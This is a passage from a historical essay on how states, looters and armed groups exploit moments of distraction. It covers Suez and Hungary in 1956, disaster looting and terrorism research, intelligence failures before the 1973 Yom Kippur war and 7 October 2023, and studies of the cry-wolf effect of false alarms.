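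Békés supports this with the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, when the Western allies were not divided and still did nothing. Kecskés adds Moscow's suppression of the 1953 uprising in East Germany. Neither is a clean comparison, because the United States was fighting in Vietnam in 1968 and the Korean War had not quite ended in June 1953. Kecskés also mentions a better one, the first Soviet intervention in Budapest, on 24 October 1956. It came before the war in Egypt could distract Washington, which did not resist that intervention either.

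Suez did affect the diplomacy over Hungary. The United States had the Hungarian question placed before the UN Security Council on 28 October. Moscow could veto any action there, which according to Békés suited an American government that wanted to appear active. Once Britain and France were themselves being criticised at the UN over Suez, they tried to move the Hungarian question to the General Assembly's emergency session on Egypt, where it would divide the delegates' attention. They had shown little concern for the Hungarians until then. On 27 October the French foreign ministry had told its UN delegate to oppose an inquiry into events in Hungary because it might set an awkward precedent for Suez.

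The Americans resisted transferring the Hungarian question to the Assembly, and it arrived there only on 4 November, when Soviet tanks were already in Budapest. The Assembly sent a peacekeeping force to Egypt but only condemned the Soviet invasion. Kecskés explains that American officials had concluded they could do nothing effective about Hungary and could therefore put all their effort into Suez, where they had influence over their allies. On this account, Washington turned to Egypt partly because it had already given up on Hungary, whereas the distraction theory requires Suez to have drawn its attention away first.

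The Suez war may also have given Moscow some political cover by making it harder for Britain and France to condemn an invasion. It did not protect the Soviet Union from blame elsewhere. A secret Soviet foreign ministry memorandum from December reported a marked increase in hostile statements in India, Pakistan, Burma, Ceylon and Indonesia, where governments compared the invasion of Hungary with the attack on Egypt. To the ministry's dismay, some Indian officials wanted closer relations with the United States, which had opposed both.

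### Did the Suez planners count on a busy Moscow?

Historians in communist Hungary claimed that Britain and France had timed their attack to exploit the uprising. Miklós Molnár, an émigré historian in Switzerland, believed that the allies had brought the Israeli attack forward when they heard the news from Budapest. The diary of Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, counts against both claims. It shows that the negotiators settled the main points of the plan on 22 October, the day before the uprising began, and does not mention Hungary in connection with the talks.

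The planners had other reasons to hurry. British and French troops had been on alert for weeks and could not stay that way indefinitely. The French military staff considered October the last suitable month for a naval operation, and the defence minister wanted to use the units waiting in Cyprus in the Algerian war. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, also thought that before the American election Washington would not dare to condemn Israel, for fear of losing Jewish voters, or to break with its two main European allies.

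Ben-Gurion feared that Moscow would retaliate against Israel alone, and on the first evening he threatened to go home. The French foreign minister, Christian Pineau, told him that the Soviet Union's troubles in Poland and Hungary made it less likely to intervene in Egypt. The French historian Georgette Elgey, who interviewed French participants, reports that the French also described the Americans as busy with the election. The French therefore used both distractions to persuade him, but the crisis in Hungary did not determine the date.

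Mollet's expectation about the election proved wrong within a day of the Israeli attack. The United States took the matter to the Security Council on 30 October, a week before the election, and sided with the Soviet Union against Britain and France. The expectation about Moscow was more accurate. On 4 November, with the invasion of Hungary under way, Khrushchev told the Presidium to take a more active part in helping Egypt, including through a demonstration at the British embassy. Kramer infers that Hungary had until then kept the Soviet leaders from responding effectively in the Middle East. But it is unclear what a less preoccupied Moscow would have done, and American pressure was what stopped the Suez operation. One such overlap also cannot show how often states time their attacks this way.

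Poland gained more from Moscow's preoccupation. Gomułka wanted to remove the defence minister, Konstantin Rokossovsky, a Soviet marshal whom Moscow had installed. Khrushchev strongly opposed this on 20 October. By the time Gomułka demanded it again on 26 October, the revolt in Hungary had given Khrushchev good reason to avoid a second conflict, and he reluctantly agreed. Kramer thinks Khrushchev might otherwise have taken a firmer stand. But Gomułka had been asking for Soviet officers to leave since before the Hungarian uprising, so he was probably lucky rather than waiting for his chance.

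### Alarms in Washington

The crisis also made American officials more alert. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent letters to Western governments and threatened Britain and France with rockets. According to the CIA's *Minutes of Meeting Held in IAC Conference Room* (1956), the Watch Committee had already met that afternoon when news of the letters arrived. Officials first asked it to reconvene, then cancelled that and called a special meeting of the Intelligence Advisory Committee, which could make authoritative estimates of Soviet intentions. The Office of the Historian's *Anglo-French Assault On the Canal Zone* lists White House conferences with Eisenhower at 10:20 a.m. and 5 p.m. that day, and another at 8:37 a.m. on election day.

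Accounts of nuclear near misses often include the night of 5 November. In the usual version, the North American Air Defense Command received four reports: unidentified aircraft over Turkey, a hundred Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria, a British Canberra bomber shot down there, and Soviet warships passing through the Dardanelles. All four supposedly had innocent explanations. The aircraft over Turkey were a flock of swans, and the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, who was returning from Moscow. The Canberra had come down because of mechanical trouble, and the ships were on a routine exercise.

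This story is poorly documented. The command that supposedly received the reports did not exist until 1957, and the explanation for the Canberra appears to be wrong. Nicolle (2003), in *Canberra Down!*, a history of the incident, found that Syrian pilots in British-built Meteor jets shot down the plane during a photographic reconnaissance flight on 6 November, the last day of the Suez war. A Syrian controller on the ground guided them. British sources at the time blamed MiG-15s flown by Soviet or Czech instructors, because Syria had no qualified MiG pilots of its own. Most of Syria's MiGs were still in crates. The false alarm was the attribution of a real loss to the Soviet bloc, which was a dangerous mistake the day after Bulganin's threats.

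The evidence for the swans, the presidential escort and the naval exercise comes mainly from accounts given decades later. These accounts may be true, but they are much weaker evidence than the minutes of 5 November, which record Bulganin's letters as the reason for the special meeting. Maloney complains that the literature on military operations in the crisis is cursory, vague or inaccurate. He uses declassified intelligence to show that the Soviet Union was moving nuclear-capable bombers and resuming long-range air operations in the Arctic that autumn. The United States sent 72 B-47 bombers on its own Arctic operation, at least half of them carrying nuclear weapons.

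Soviet leaders had similar reports to interpret. On 30 October Zhukov told the Presidium that military transport aircraft were gathering around Vienna. They were British planes bringing relief supplies for Budapest. Kramer, who translated and annotated Malin's notes, could not establish whether Zhukov knew this or suspected preparations for a military operation.

The best evidence that Suez reduced American vigilance comes from several weeks before the Hungarian uprising. On 7 September Eisenhower's daily intelligence briefing reported that the Soviet Union had cancelled leave throughout its armed forces. CIA analysts took this as a signal to Britain and France over the canal. As far as Maloney can tell, nobody connected it with the growing unrest in Poland. The Soviet purpose is still uncertain, so the analysts may have been right. But six weeks later Soviet troops were advancing on Warsaw,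 and according to Békés the October events in Poland and Hungary took Washington completely by surprise.

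## Disaster research since the 1950s: helping, looting and terrorism

During the Cold War, US government agencies paid sociologists to study peacetime disasters. According to *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006), the agencies wanted to know whether people would panic or lose heart after a nuclear strike. The results also bear on hostile action, because a flood or an earthquake occupies the police and empties buildings. Unlike the crises of 1941 and 1956, these disasters are not started by a government.

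### Panic and looting in the field studies

Between 1950 and 1954, researchers from the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago interviewed survivors in disaster areas. *Disaster Research*, an encyclopedia article on the field, credits their project with making fieldwork the main way of gathering evidence. One of the researchers, Charles Fritz, came to think that disasters often did people good. His paper *Disasters and Mental Health* (1996), written in 1961, asks why large disasters "produce such mentally healthy conditions". Other studies of the period reported that residents dropped old quarrels, searched for victims themselves and supported each other.

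Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes continued this work at the Disaster Research Center (now at the University of Delaware), which they helped to found. They found that panic was rare because it needs an unusual set of conditions. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists them: people think they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the exits seem to be closing, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. The centre studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance.

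After tornadoes in Arkansas in 1952, the Chicago researchers found that 58% of the people they interviewed in the stricken areas had heard stories of looting, but only 9% had lost property that they thought looters might have taken. In *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters*, Quarantelli (1994) wrote that the few looters in a typical disaster act alone and in secret, usually come from outside the area and take things of little value. In riots, by contrast, residents loot openly and many of their neighbours approve.

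Quarantelli also reported that ordinary crime usually falls during an emergency. Part of the fall could be due to police ignoring minor offences, but surveys of residents did not reveal a surge in unreported crime. Still, interviews are a poor way to count thefts, since thieves seldom admit to stealing and the owner of a flooded shop may not know what is missing. Quarantelli limited his conclusion to rich Western societies. In a later review, *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities*, he accepted that mass looting can follow a catastrophe if other social conditions encourage it.

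### Neighbours as guards

After a disaster, a neighborhood may be watched by as many people as before, even if fewer police officers are on patrol. After a tornado, residents clear debris together in the street and ask strangers what they want. A damaged suburb may therefore be better guarded than on an ordinary working day, when everyone is out. According to Tierney and colleagues, research had shown by the 1960s that this informal control increases in disasters and helps keep crime down. On the Caribbean island of St Croix in 1989, the owners of a wrecked trailer park stood at its gate and screened people coming in, according to Deseret News' *St. Croix Is Slowly Recovering from Hugo* (1989).

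Neighbours can keep watch only if they have stayed, so this protection fails in an evacuated district. It works best against a looter who looks out of place and is carrying something conspicuous, such as a television. Neighbours have little chance of spotting a false insurance claim or a bomber who has lived among them for years.

### New York, St Croix and New Orleans

On the evening of 13 July 1977, lightning knocked out power lines supplying New York City, and by about half past nine the city was dark. Some areas had no electricity for 25 hours. Looters and rioters damaged 1,616 stores, and the city had more than 1,000 fires, according to Clio's *Brooklyn in the 1977 Blackout*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cost of an Urban Blackout* (1978) reported 3,776 arrests, two deaths and 418 injured police officers. It put the cost of the disorder at $136.8 million of the blackout's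 total of about $310 million. Corwin and Miles (1978), in *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout*, estimated the total at more than $350 million and attributed almost half of it to looting and arson.

Crime had fallen when New York lost power in November 1965, so darkness and busy police were not enough to cause the looting in the 1977 blackout. Wohlenberg (1982), in *Geography of Civility Revisited*, found that the number of poor residents in each part of the city accounted for half of the variation in how many stores looters hit. Part of that may reflect size, because an area with more people probably has more shops. Poverty also explains where the looting happened better than why it happened in 1977 and not in 1965. Some people had apparently learned from the first blackout. A rioter in Harlem told Newsweek, as later quoted in Reason magazine, "We made a mistake in '65".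 Nobody could have planned for the lightning that caused the 1977 blackout, but he recognised the opportunity when it came. The police noticed the looting and responded, as the number of arrests shows, but they could not protect every shopping street at once.

Hurricane Hugo struck St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, on 17 September 1989. Hundreds of people looted shops over the next three days, and the authorities said some police officers and National Guard members joined in, according to Deseret News' *St. Croix Struggling in Aftermath of Hugo* (1989). President George H. W. Bush sent 1,100 troops and 170 federal agents and marshals to restore order. The Los Angeles Times' *Troops Sent In After Hurricane Leave St. Croix* reported that about 20 people faced looting charges, including a police captain and the vice president of a local bank.

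Researchers have blamed the St Croix looting on a combination of conditions. The storm destroyed or damaged most homes, local officials were ineffective, and the island already had a corrupt police force, high crime and deep inequality. The banker's arrest suggests that not everyone looted out of need. Quarantelli called the combination of conditions extremely unusual. Neighbours usually keep watch when officials do not, but under these conditions many of those who might have guarded the shops were looting them.

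New Orleans, which Hurricane Katrina flooded on 29 August 2005, is harder to judge. For *Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina* (2006), Barsky, Trainor and Torres interviewed 64 people in Louisiana that September. By 28 September, a temporary jail at the main railway station had recorded 237 looting arrests. Because the city had averaged almost 49 thefts and burglaries a day in 2004, they suggested that crime had gone down. This comparison is weak because it sets arrests against reported crimes and most residents had left. The criminologists Kelly Frailing and Dee Wood Harper compared burglary rates in the month before the flood and the month after, and concluded that looting had not been rare.

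People disagreed about what counted as looting. A police officer at the station estimated that three-quarters of the people involved had taken things they needed to survive, while an evacuee thought four-fifths had taken luxuries. Some officers arrested people for acts that other officers ignored.

### How looting stories drew police away from rescue

On 31 August, while many people were still waiting for boats and helicopters, Mayor Ray Nagin ordered about 1,500 New Orleans police officers to leave search and rescue and deal with looters. Some looting did happen, but *Disaster mythology*, which later compared the news coverage with earlier research, found that media reports of it mainly repeated second-hand accounts. Tierney and colleagues describe how journalists covered the city first as the scene of a riot and then as a war zone. They argue that these stories led officials to adopt harmful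 strategies.

Fear of looters also kept people in danger. One man told Barsky and colleagues that he had seen the news and wanted to protect his belongings, so police had to force him out of his flat after the flood. An official from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, said its staff had taken charge of a pharmacy's medical supplies at the owners' request, but news coverage made it look as if they were breaking in.

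The order of 31 August diverted responders partly because of unreliable rumours. Nobody can say how many people died as a result. It shows that a city can lose much of its capacity to respond without any action by an attacker, and that an attacker who understood this could start such rumours deliberately.

### Burglary, violence and fraud

Later crime figures mostly support the older finding for the emergency itself. Next City's *The Myth of Disaster Looting* reports that New York's crime rate fell by a third after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, crime in the affected areas fell by 18.2% from the previous year, compared with 6.6% nationally. Total crime can fall even if one offence becomes more common, however, and Japan also had reports of thefts from empty homes and shops, where no neighbours remained to keep watch.

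Violence can follow a different course from theft. FBI figures show that the murder rate in New Orleans dropped immediately after Katrina, rose for six months and returned to its earlier level after July 2006. The delay suggests that the distraction of the first days did not cause the rise, though the rate is uncertain because nobody knew exactly how many people were living in the city.

Fraud is the crime that best fits a window of reduced vigilance. Quarantelli noted that false damage claims and the illegal collection of relief supplies sometimes happen on a large scale, but during recovery, after the immediate danger has passed. Relief agencies need to pay people who have lost their documents along with their homes, so they accept weaker proof. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that about 16% of FEMA's payments to individuals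 after Katrina and Hurricane Rita, or roughly $1 billion, were improper and potentially fraudulent. Some applicants had given a post office box as the address of their damaged home, which an ordinary check would have caught. The true cost of fraud could be lower, because some of the improper payments probably went to people who had made honest mistakes, or higher, because the auditors had not tested for insurance fraud or bogus damage claims. Their estimate also had a wide margin of error, from about $600 million to $1.4 billion.

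### Terrorism after natural disasters

Armed groups may see a disaster differently because they already want to attack. After floods devastated Pakistan in 2010, its foreign minister warned that the Taliban might take advantage, and press reports described militants doing so. In *Earthquakes, hurricanes, and terrorism*, Berrebi and Ostwald (2011) tested whether such cases are part of a pattern, using records of terrorist attacks and natural disasters in 167 countries from 1970 to 2007. Their statistical model allowed for worldwide changes from year to year and compared each country with itself over time, so a country that is always both violent and prone to earthquakes would not create a false connection between disasters and terrorism.

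They found that 25,000 additional disaster deaths led to about 33% more deaths from terrorism the following year. The number of attacks rose by about 22% and the number of wounded by about 16%. In simplified form, the model for terrorism deaths is

T = B × exp(0.328D),

where B is the number of deaths from terrorism expected without the disaster and D is the previous year's disaster deaths divided by 25,000. With D at 1, the formula gives an increase of 39%. The published 33% is a common approximation that works better for small changes. The margin of error is wide, and runs from about 14% to 70%.

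Disasters that kill 25,000 people are very rare. In 95% of the yearly country records, natural disasters killed 300 people or fewer, and for 300 deaths the formula gives an increase of only 0.4%. The main estimate therefore depends heavily on a few catastrophes. But Berrebi and Ostwald also found more terrorism when they measured disasters by their number or by how many people they affected. They also tested whether future disasters "predicted" present terrorism, which would have suggested a flaw in the method, and found no such effect.

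The increase appeared in poor and middle-income countries but not in rich ones. Rich governments presumably have enough police and soldiers to handle a disaster without leaving other places unguarded. They can also rebuild faster and compensate more people, so the income difference is consistent with either reduced vigilance or resentment as the cause of the increase.

Berrebi and Ostwald took both explanations seriously. A government that sends soldiers to rescue people has fewer left to guard ministries and barracks, which makes those targets easier to attack. A disaster can also create grievances, especially if relief is slow or goes to the government's supporters, and a regime that fears unrest may respond with repression. *Earthquakes and Terrorism* develops the second explanation. It argues that a medium-sized earthquake can provoke anger at a poor government response while leaving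 most of the state's coercive power intact. Rebels then have a new reason to fight but are too weak for open war, so they turn to terrorism.

Timing should help to separate distraction from grievance as explanations, because distraction is greatest at the start and resentment takes time to build. Yearly data obscure the timing, however. The Indian Ocean tsunami struck on 26 December 2004, so an attack one week later counted as an attack in the following year. Across all countries, Berrebi and Ostwald found no clear rise in terrorism deaths in the year of the disaster itself. After earthquakes, floods and similar disasters, the effect was larger in the second year than in the first, by which time the police would have returned to their normal work. That favours grievance, or a slow recovery by the armed groups themselves.

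Berrebi and Ostwald's *Exploiting the Chaos* (2013) separated domestic terrorism from transnational terrorism, which crosses borders. Using data on 176 countries for the same years as their previous study, they found that both kinds increased after disasters. Transnational attacks on governments rose immediately, which Berrebi and Ostwald interpreted as an attempt to exploit weakened targets. Domestic attacks on governments rose later, perhaps after the public had judged the official response.

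This is the best statistical evidence that some groups exploit the disorder, but it has another possible explanation. An earthquake can destroy a local group's weapons and kill its members, while a group based abroad loses nothing. The foreign group could strike first even if both saw the same opportunity. Neither study measured vigilance directly or examined what the attackers had said to each other.

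In *Ripe moments for terror attacks*, Akcinaroglu and Evirgen (2026) reached nearly the opposite result for disasters. They argue that armed groups weigh the advantage of striking a distracted state against the damage to their reputation. Their summary of the work, *Terrorists weigh risks to their reputation when deciding which crises to exploit*, reports results for 169 countries from 1980 to 2014. The predicted number of attacks a year rose from 35 to 57 as a security crisis grew from low hostility to war between states, and increased 1.5 times in financial crises. In humanitarian crises, it fell from 43 to less than one.

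Such a steep fall is probably the model's prediction for the few worst disasters, not for a typical one. The examples are more persuasive. After the 1999 earthquake in Turkey, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, an armed group that had fought the Turkish state for years, held back from attacks and offered to donate blood. The Free Aceh Movement, a separatist group in Indonesia, declared a ceasefire after the 2004 tsunami. But Berrebi and Ostwald point to Sri Lanka and Thailand, where attacks increased after the same tsunami. Both studies could be right if groups hold back while people are burying their dead and resume later, but testing this would require monthly data.

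Looters and armed groups differ mainly in what they had before the disaster. A flood gives most people no reason to rob neighbours whose help they may soon need, and the mass looting in New York and on St Croix owed much to existing poverty and inequality. An armed group already has an aim, weapons and members, so it can use an opportunity that most people would ignore. It may still wait if its own supporters are among the victims. Attackers who do not depend on local goodwill have less reason to hold back, which would fit the immediate rise in transnational attacks on governments after disasters.

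## The 1973 Middle East war and the effect of repeated false alarms

At two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked the Israeli forces that had occupied the Sinai Peninsula and the Golan Heights since 1967. Twice in the previous twelve months, Israel's military intelligence branch had played down warnings of war, and both times no war came. Some accounts blame those earlier alarms for the surprise. Others say the branch would have dismissed the October warnings anyway because of a theory it held about Egypt.

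### Two alarms that passed

In November 1972 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes the meetings that followed. Eli Zeira, the new head of military intelligence, put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the Suez Canal "close to zero". The prime minister, Golda Meir, told her ministers that a war wasn't logical but might happen. Within weeks Israel learned that Sadat had postponed the plan.

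The second alarm came in April 1973, when Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late President Nasser and the Mossad's best source in Cairo, sent the code word for imminent war and predicted an attack in mid-May. Zeira's branch again thought war very unlikely, but the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, began preparing the army under the code name Blue-White. In the usual account, they called up some reservists and moved a few units forward, at considerable expense, and no attack came. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, much of the artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the canal after Egypt's exercise ended that spring. Egypt was now better placed to attack, and Israeli observers had all summer to get used to seeing the equipment there.

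The historian Yoav Gelber disputes the usual account. In *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), he uses the minutes of government and general staff meetings to argue that nobody in charge thought war was imminent in the spring of 1973. He says the reservists were there for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, and that the government's main response was to tell the army to be ready for war by the end of the summer. If he is right, Israel did not carry out a large mobilisation over a false alarm, and the cry-wolf explanation loses its best example.

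On 1 October Egypt began an exercise called Tahrir 41, calling up reserves, cancelling leave and moving ammunition to the canal. The exercise was cover for the attack, and it was convincing partly because most of the men taking part thought it was only an exercise. Israel later questioned some 4,000 captured soldiers, and 95% had learned of the war only on the morning it started. Israeli analysts had also watched similar exercises end peacefully in earlier years.

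### False alarms or a fixed belief?

The Agranat Commission (1974), which the government appointed under Supreme Court president Shimon Agranat, gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. The first was the branch's "obdurate adherence" to what Israelis called the conception, the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. The second was Zeira's promise, on which the army had based its defence plans, that he could always give enough notice for an orderly call-up of the reserves. The third was that analysts explained away numerous warnings as signs of an exercise in Egypt and defensive preparations in Syria.

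The conception had come largely from Marwan's own reports and had once been roughly accurate. Sadat then decided that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles would protect a short advance across the canal, which was all he needed to restart diplomacy. Marwan told the Mossad about this change, but the analysts kept the old conception.

Zeira called a canal crossing almost impossible in December 1972, months before the alarm of spring 1973, so that alarm cannot have caused his view. The cry-wolf explanation fits Dayan and Elazar better, since they prepared for war in the spring but waited in October. In his memoirs, Sadat quoted Dayan as saying that Egypt had twice made him mobilise, at ten million dollars a time, and that he had therefore not taken the third occasion seriously. The remark is famous, but it is second-hand, and Sadat had himself deceived Dayan.

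The meeting at Meir's residence on 3 October is better evidence. Syria had 850 tanks near the front, compared with 250 during the spring scare, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries instead of two. Aryeh Shalev, the head of research in military intelligence, told Meir that the risk of war was low and reminded her that his branch had been right in May. She shook his hand and thanked him for calming her down. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* argues that the spring scare also strengthened the belief that Egypt and Syria were too afraid of the Israeli army to start a large war. The false alarm probably did harm by making Meir and her ministers trust the analysts who had dismissed it, whose reasoning was by then out of date.

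Some loss of trust in a source after false alarms is reasonable. Suppose leaders think a source is equally likely to be good, with half its warnings correct, or poor, with a tenth correct. Its first warning then has a 30% chance of being true. After two false alarms, they should suspect that the source is poor, and the third warning has only a 19% chance of being true. With a country's survival at stake, that is still enough reason to call up reservists. Two false alarms could justify some extra doubt, but not the "low probability" of war that the intelligence branch was still reporting on 5 October.

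Uri Bar-Joseph, who has written several books on the war, puts most of the blame on Zeira. In *The Historian Who Says Israel Didn't Screw Up the Yom Kippur War*, an interview with Aderet (2023), he called the failure Zeira's own and not a lapse of the whole system. His main evidence concerns secret listening devices in Egypt, which only Zeira could order switched on. Ginsburg, in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, reports testimony that the chief analyst asked for this several times a day during the week before the war, and that Zeira refused. Bar-Joseph argues that Zeira also let his superiors think the devices were working. If so, the superiors would have taken the absence of alarming intercepts as reassurance. Bar-Joseph admits that Zeira's motive may never be fully explained, as The Wilson Quarterly (2014) reports.

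The historian Avi Shlaim, in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976), put more of the blame on the system. He thought the Agranat Commission had judged the evidence with hindsight and made too little of Arab deception and of noise, the misleading information that Wohlstetter described at Pearl Harbor. He also criticised letting a single agency produce every estimate the cabinet saw. Bar-Joseph is persuasive about the devices, because intercepted orders might have convinced even a sceptic. But Zeira had been in the job for only a year, and the commission found that the conception was older than his appointment. A different chief might have switched the devices on, but he would still have inherited the conception and the agency's monopoly on estimates.

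### Why Yom Kippur?

Egyptian and Syrian planners chose the holiest day of the Jewish year to surprise Israel and slow its response, according to the Department of Defense's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. Many Israelis would be away, and radio and television would be off the air. The planners also had other requirements, and Mohamed el-Gamasy, Egypt's chief of operations, wrote in his memoirs that he had studied the moonlight and the currents in the canal. The holiday helped determine the date, but Sadat had told his commanders to prepare for war almost a year earlier.

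On 28 September, gunmen from a Palestinian group under Syrian control seized Jewish emigrants on a train in Austria. Brookings says the attack may have been a deliberate diversion, and Shlaim lists it among the Arab deceptions, but neither cites a Syrian order. Meir, who was already in Strasbourg, went on to Vienna and returned home only on 2 October. Her absence probably mattered less than the advice she got, because she was back for the meeting on 3 October and accepted Shalev's assurances.

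Before the attack, the Egyptians could not tell whether their deception was working. According to a source's report published by the Israel State Archives, they were surprised by Israel's lack of reaction and thought the Israelis were either confident and waiting to destroy them or unaware of what was happening.

Marwan's final warning reached Israel before dawn on the 6th. It gave six in the evening as the time of attack, four hours later than the attack actually began. Army plans assumed at least two days to mobilise, and there were less than ten hours left. Some people had switched off their radios for the holiday, so the army sent messengers to homes and synagogues. But the holiday also made most reservists easy to find and left the roads almost empty. The commission praised the army for mobilising "at unprecedented speed", although some of that speed must have come from urgency.

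Part of the morning's delay came from a disagreement over mobilisation that was unrelated to Yom Kippur. At a meeting soon after eight, Elazar wanted a large mobilisation and Dayan a partial one, as Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records. Elazar had put the regular army on high alert the day before, despite the intelligence estimate, according to Even (2019), in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*. On the Golan, 177 Israeli tanks nevertheless faced about 1,400 Syrian ones, and Israel lost some 300 tanks on the two fronts in the first days. Surprise clearly helped the attackers at the start, but it is much less clear that the same surprise would have helped them less on an ordinary weekday, with traffic on the roads and reservists at work.

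### An American alert during Watergate

By late October Israel was winning and had nearly surrounded an Egyptian army. President Richard Nixon, meanwhile, was fighting to stay in office. On Saturday 20 October he had the Watergate special prosecutor dismissed, after the attorney general and his deputy refused to do it, and members of Congress increasingly called for impeachment. According to William Quandt (2023), a political scientist who worked in the White House at the time, Nixon's political collapse distracted him and left Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, as the key American decision-maker.

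At 9:35 p.m. on 24 October, the Soviet ambassador telephoned Kissinger and read him a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together, and said that Moscow might otherwise act alone. Kissinger and Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, decided not to wake the president, who had sounded desperate on the telephone that evening. A small group of officials met at about 10:40. An hour later the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, their highest level of readiness since the Cuban missile crisis. The group also moved two aircraft carriers, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and alerted an airborne division.

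The president's distraction may have made the American response stronger. Kissinger told Haig, "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning president". The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, later said the alert was meant to show Moscow that the United States could still react.

Historians disagree about whether Moscow was exploiting Watergate. Mosaic's *Newly Translated Documents Reveal the Extent of the Soviet Union's Escalation* (2018) says that Soviet documents show Brezhnev trying to use Nixon's troubles to secure an Arab victory. The Pentagon's official history says that Soviet leaders barely understood the scandal. It says Brezhnev added the threat to send troops himself, as a bluff, because he suspected that Kissinger had let Israel go on fighting after the ceasefire. This explanation is more convincing because Kissinger had done so and Moscow had no serious plans to send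 troops.

This is a good example of a capable response under a distracted leader, but the threat was easy to detect. Brezhnev announced it by telephone to an official who had thought about little except the war for weeks, and nobody had to pick the letter out from many harmless ones. The officials noticed the threat but mistook a bluff for a plan. The alert also met suspicion at home. According to Time's *Seven Tumultuous Days*, at least three journalists at a press conference the next day asked, in effect, whether it was meant to distract the public from Watergate.

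### Testing the cry-wolf effect

Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, studied false alarms in the laboratory and published the results in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his basic experiment, volunteers were told that they would soon receive an electric shock. The experimenter cancelled the threat before the shock came, and later announced another. Breznitz measured bodily signs of fear, such as heart rate, and found a weaker reaction to the second threat, which is the cry-wolf effect in its simplest form. The experiment shows that people become less afraid after a false alarm, but people who are less afraid may still take shelter.

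Researchers can study the effect of false alarms under real danger by looking at tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of American warnings are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004, using a statistical model to account for other influences on casualties. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. They concluded that forecasters could not save lives simply by issuing more warnings, because the extra false alarms would cancel the benefit.

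Surveys have produced different results. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto questioned 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they would take shelter, and residents' estimates of the rate did not correlate with the true one. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would act. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), a study of coastal residents in the Carolinas, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that Hurricane Bertha, which had been a false alarm for many residents in July 1996, had little influence on whether they left for Hurricane Fran two months later.

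The casualty study measures the most important outcome, but its data don't show whether anyone ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways its model did not account for. Researchers asked people directly in the surveys, but people often act less bravely or sensibly in a tornado than they say they will. It is also unclear how false alarms could discourage residents who don't know how common they are, unless neighbours or local broadcasters pass on a general scepticism.

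Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn avoided some of these problems by controlling the false alarms in an experiment. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. Salting cost money, and failing to salt before a frost cost much more. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction in the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast made people follow the advice more often and make better decisions. Israel's leaders did receive something like a probability in 1973, but it was wrong, and adding a probability doesn't help when the forecaster is confidently wrong.

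### 7 October 2023

Fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, again on a holiday, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Summaries of the Israeli army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, described a belief much like the conception of 1973, that Hamas wanted calm and economic benefits and that Israeli strength deterred it. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year beforehand, but that officers considered it beyond the group's abilities. When an intelligence analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely followed the plan, a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

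Earlier false alarms contributed on the last night before the Hamas attack. Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work across the border. They had done this before without attacking, so officers thought an exercise was more likely. The security service sent a small team south as a precaution. The analysts who watched Tahrir 41 had reasoned similarly, and in both cases past exercises had been more common than attacks.

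Hamas may also have postponed an earlier attack. According to minutes of its leaders' meetings, which The New York Times described in 2024, it considered striking in autumn 2022 but waited while it sought help from Iran and Hezbollah. An intelligence service that warned of war in 2022 would have looked wrong, just as the Mossad did after Sadat changed his plans in December 1972.

The army had also diverted troops to the West Bank, where violence was rising. Israeli journalists reported that two commando companies, about 100 soldiers, had moved there from the Gaza border two days before the attack. The army's inquiry counted 767 soldiers defending the border against more than 5,000 people who crossed it in several waves. Keeping the commandos at the border would have added about an eighth to that force. They might have saved a village or a base, but they could hardly have stopped the invasion.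 The decision to guard the border so thinly mattered more, and it followed from the belief that Hamas was deterred.

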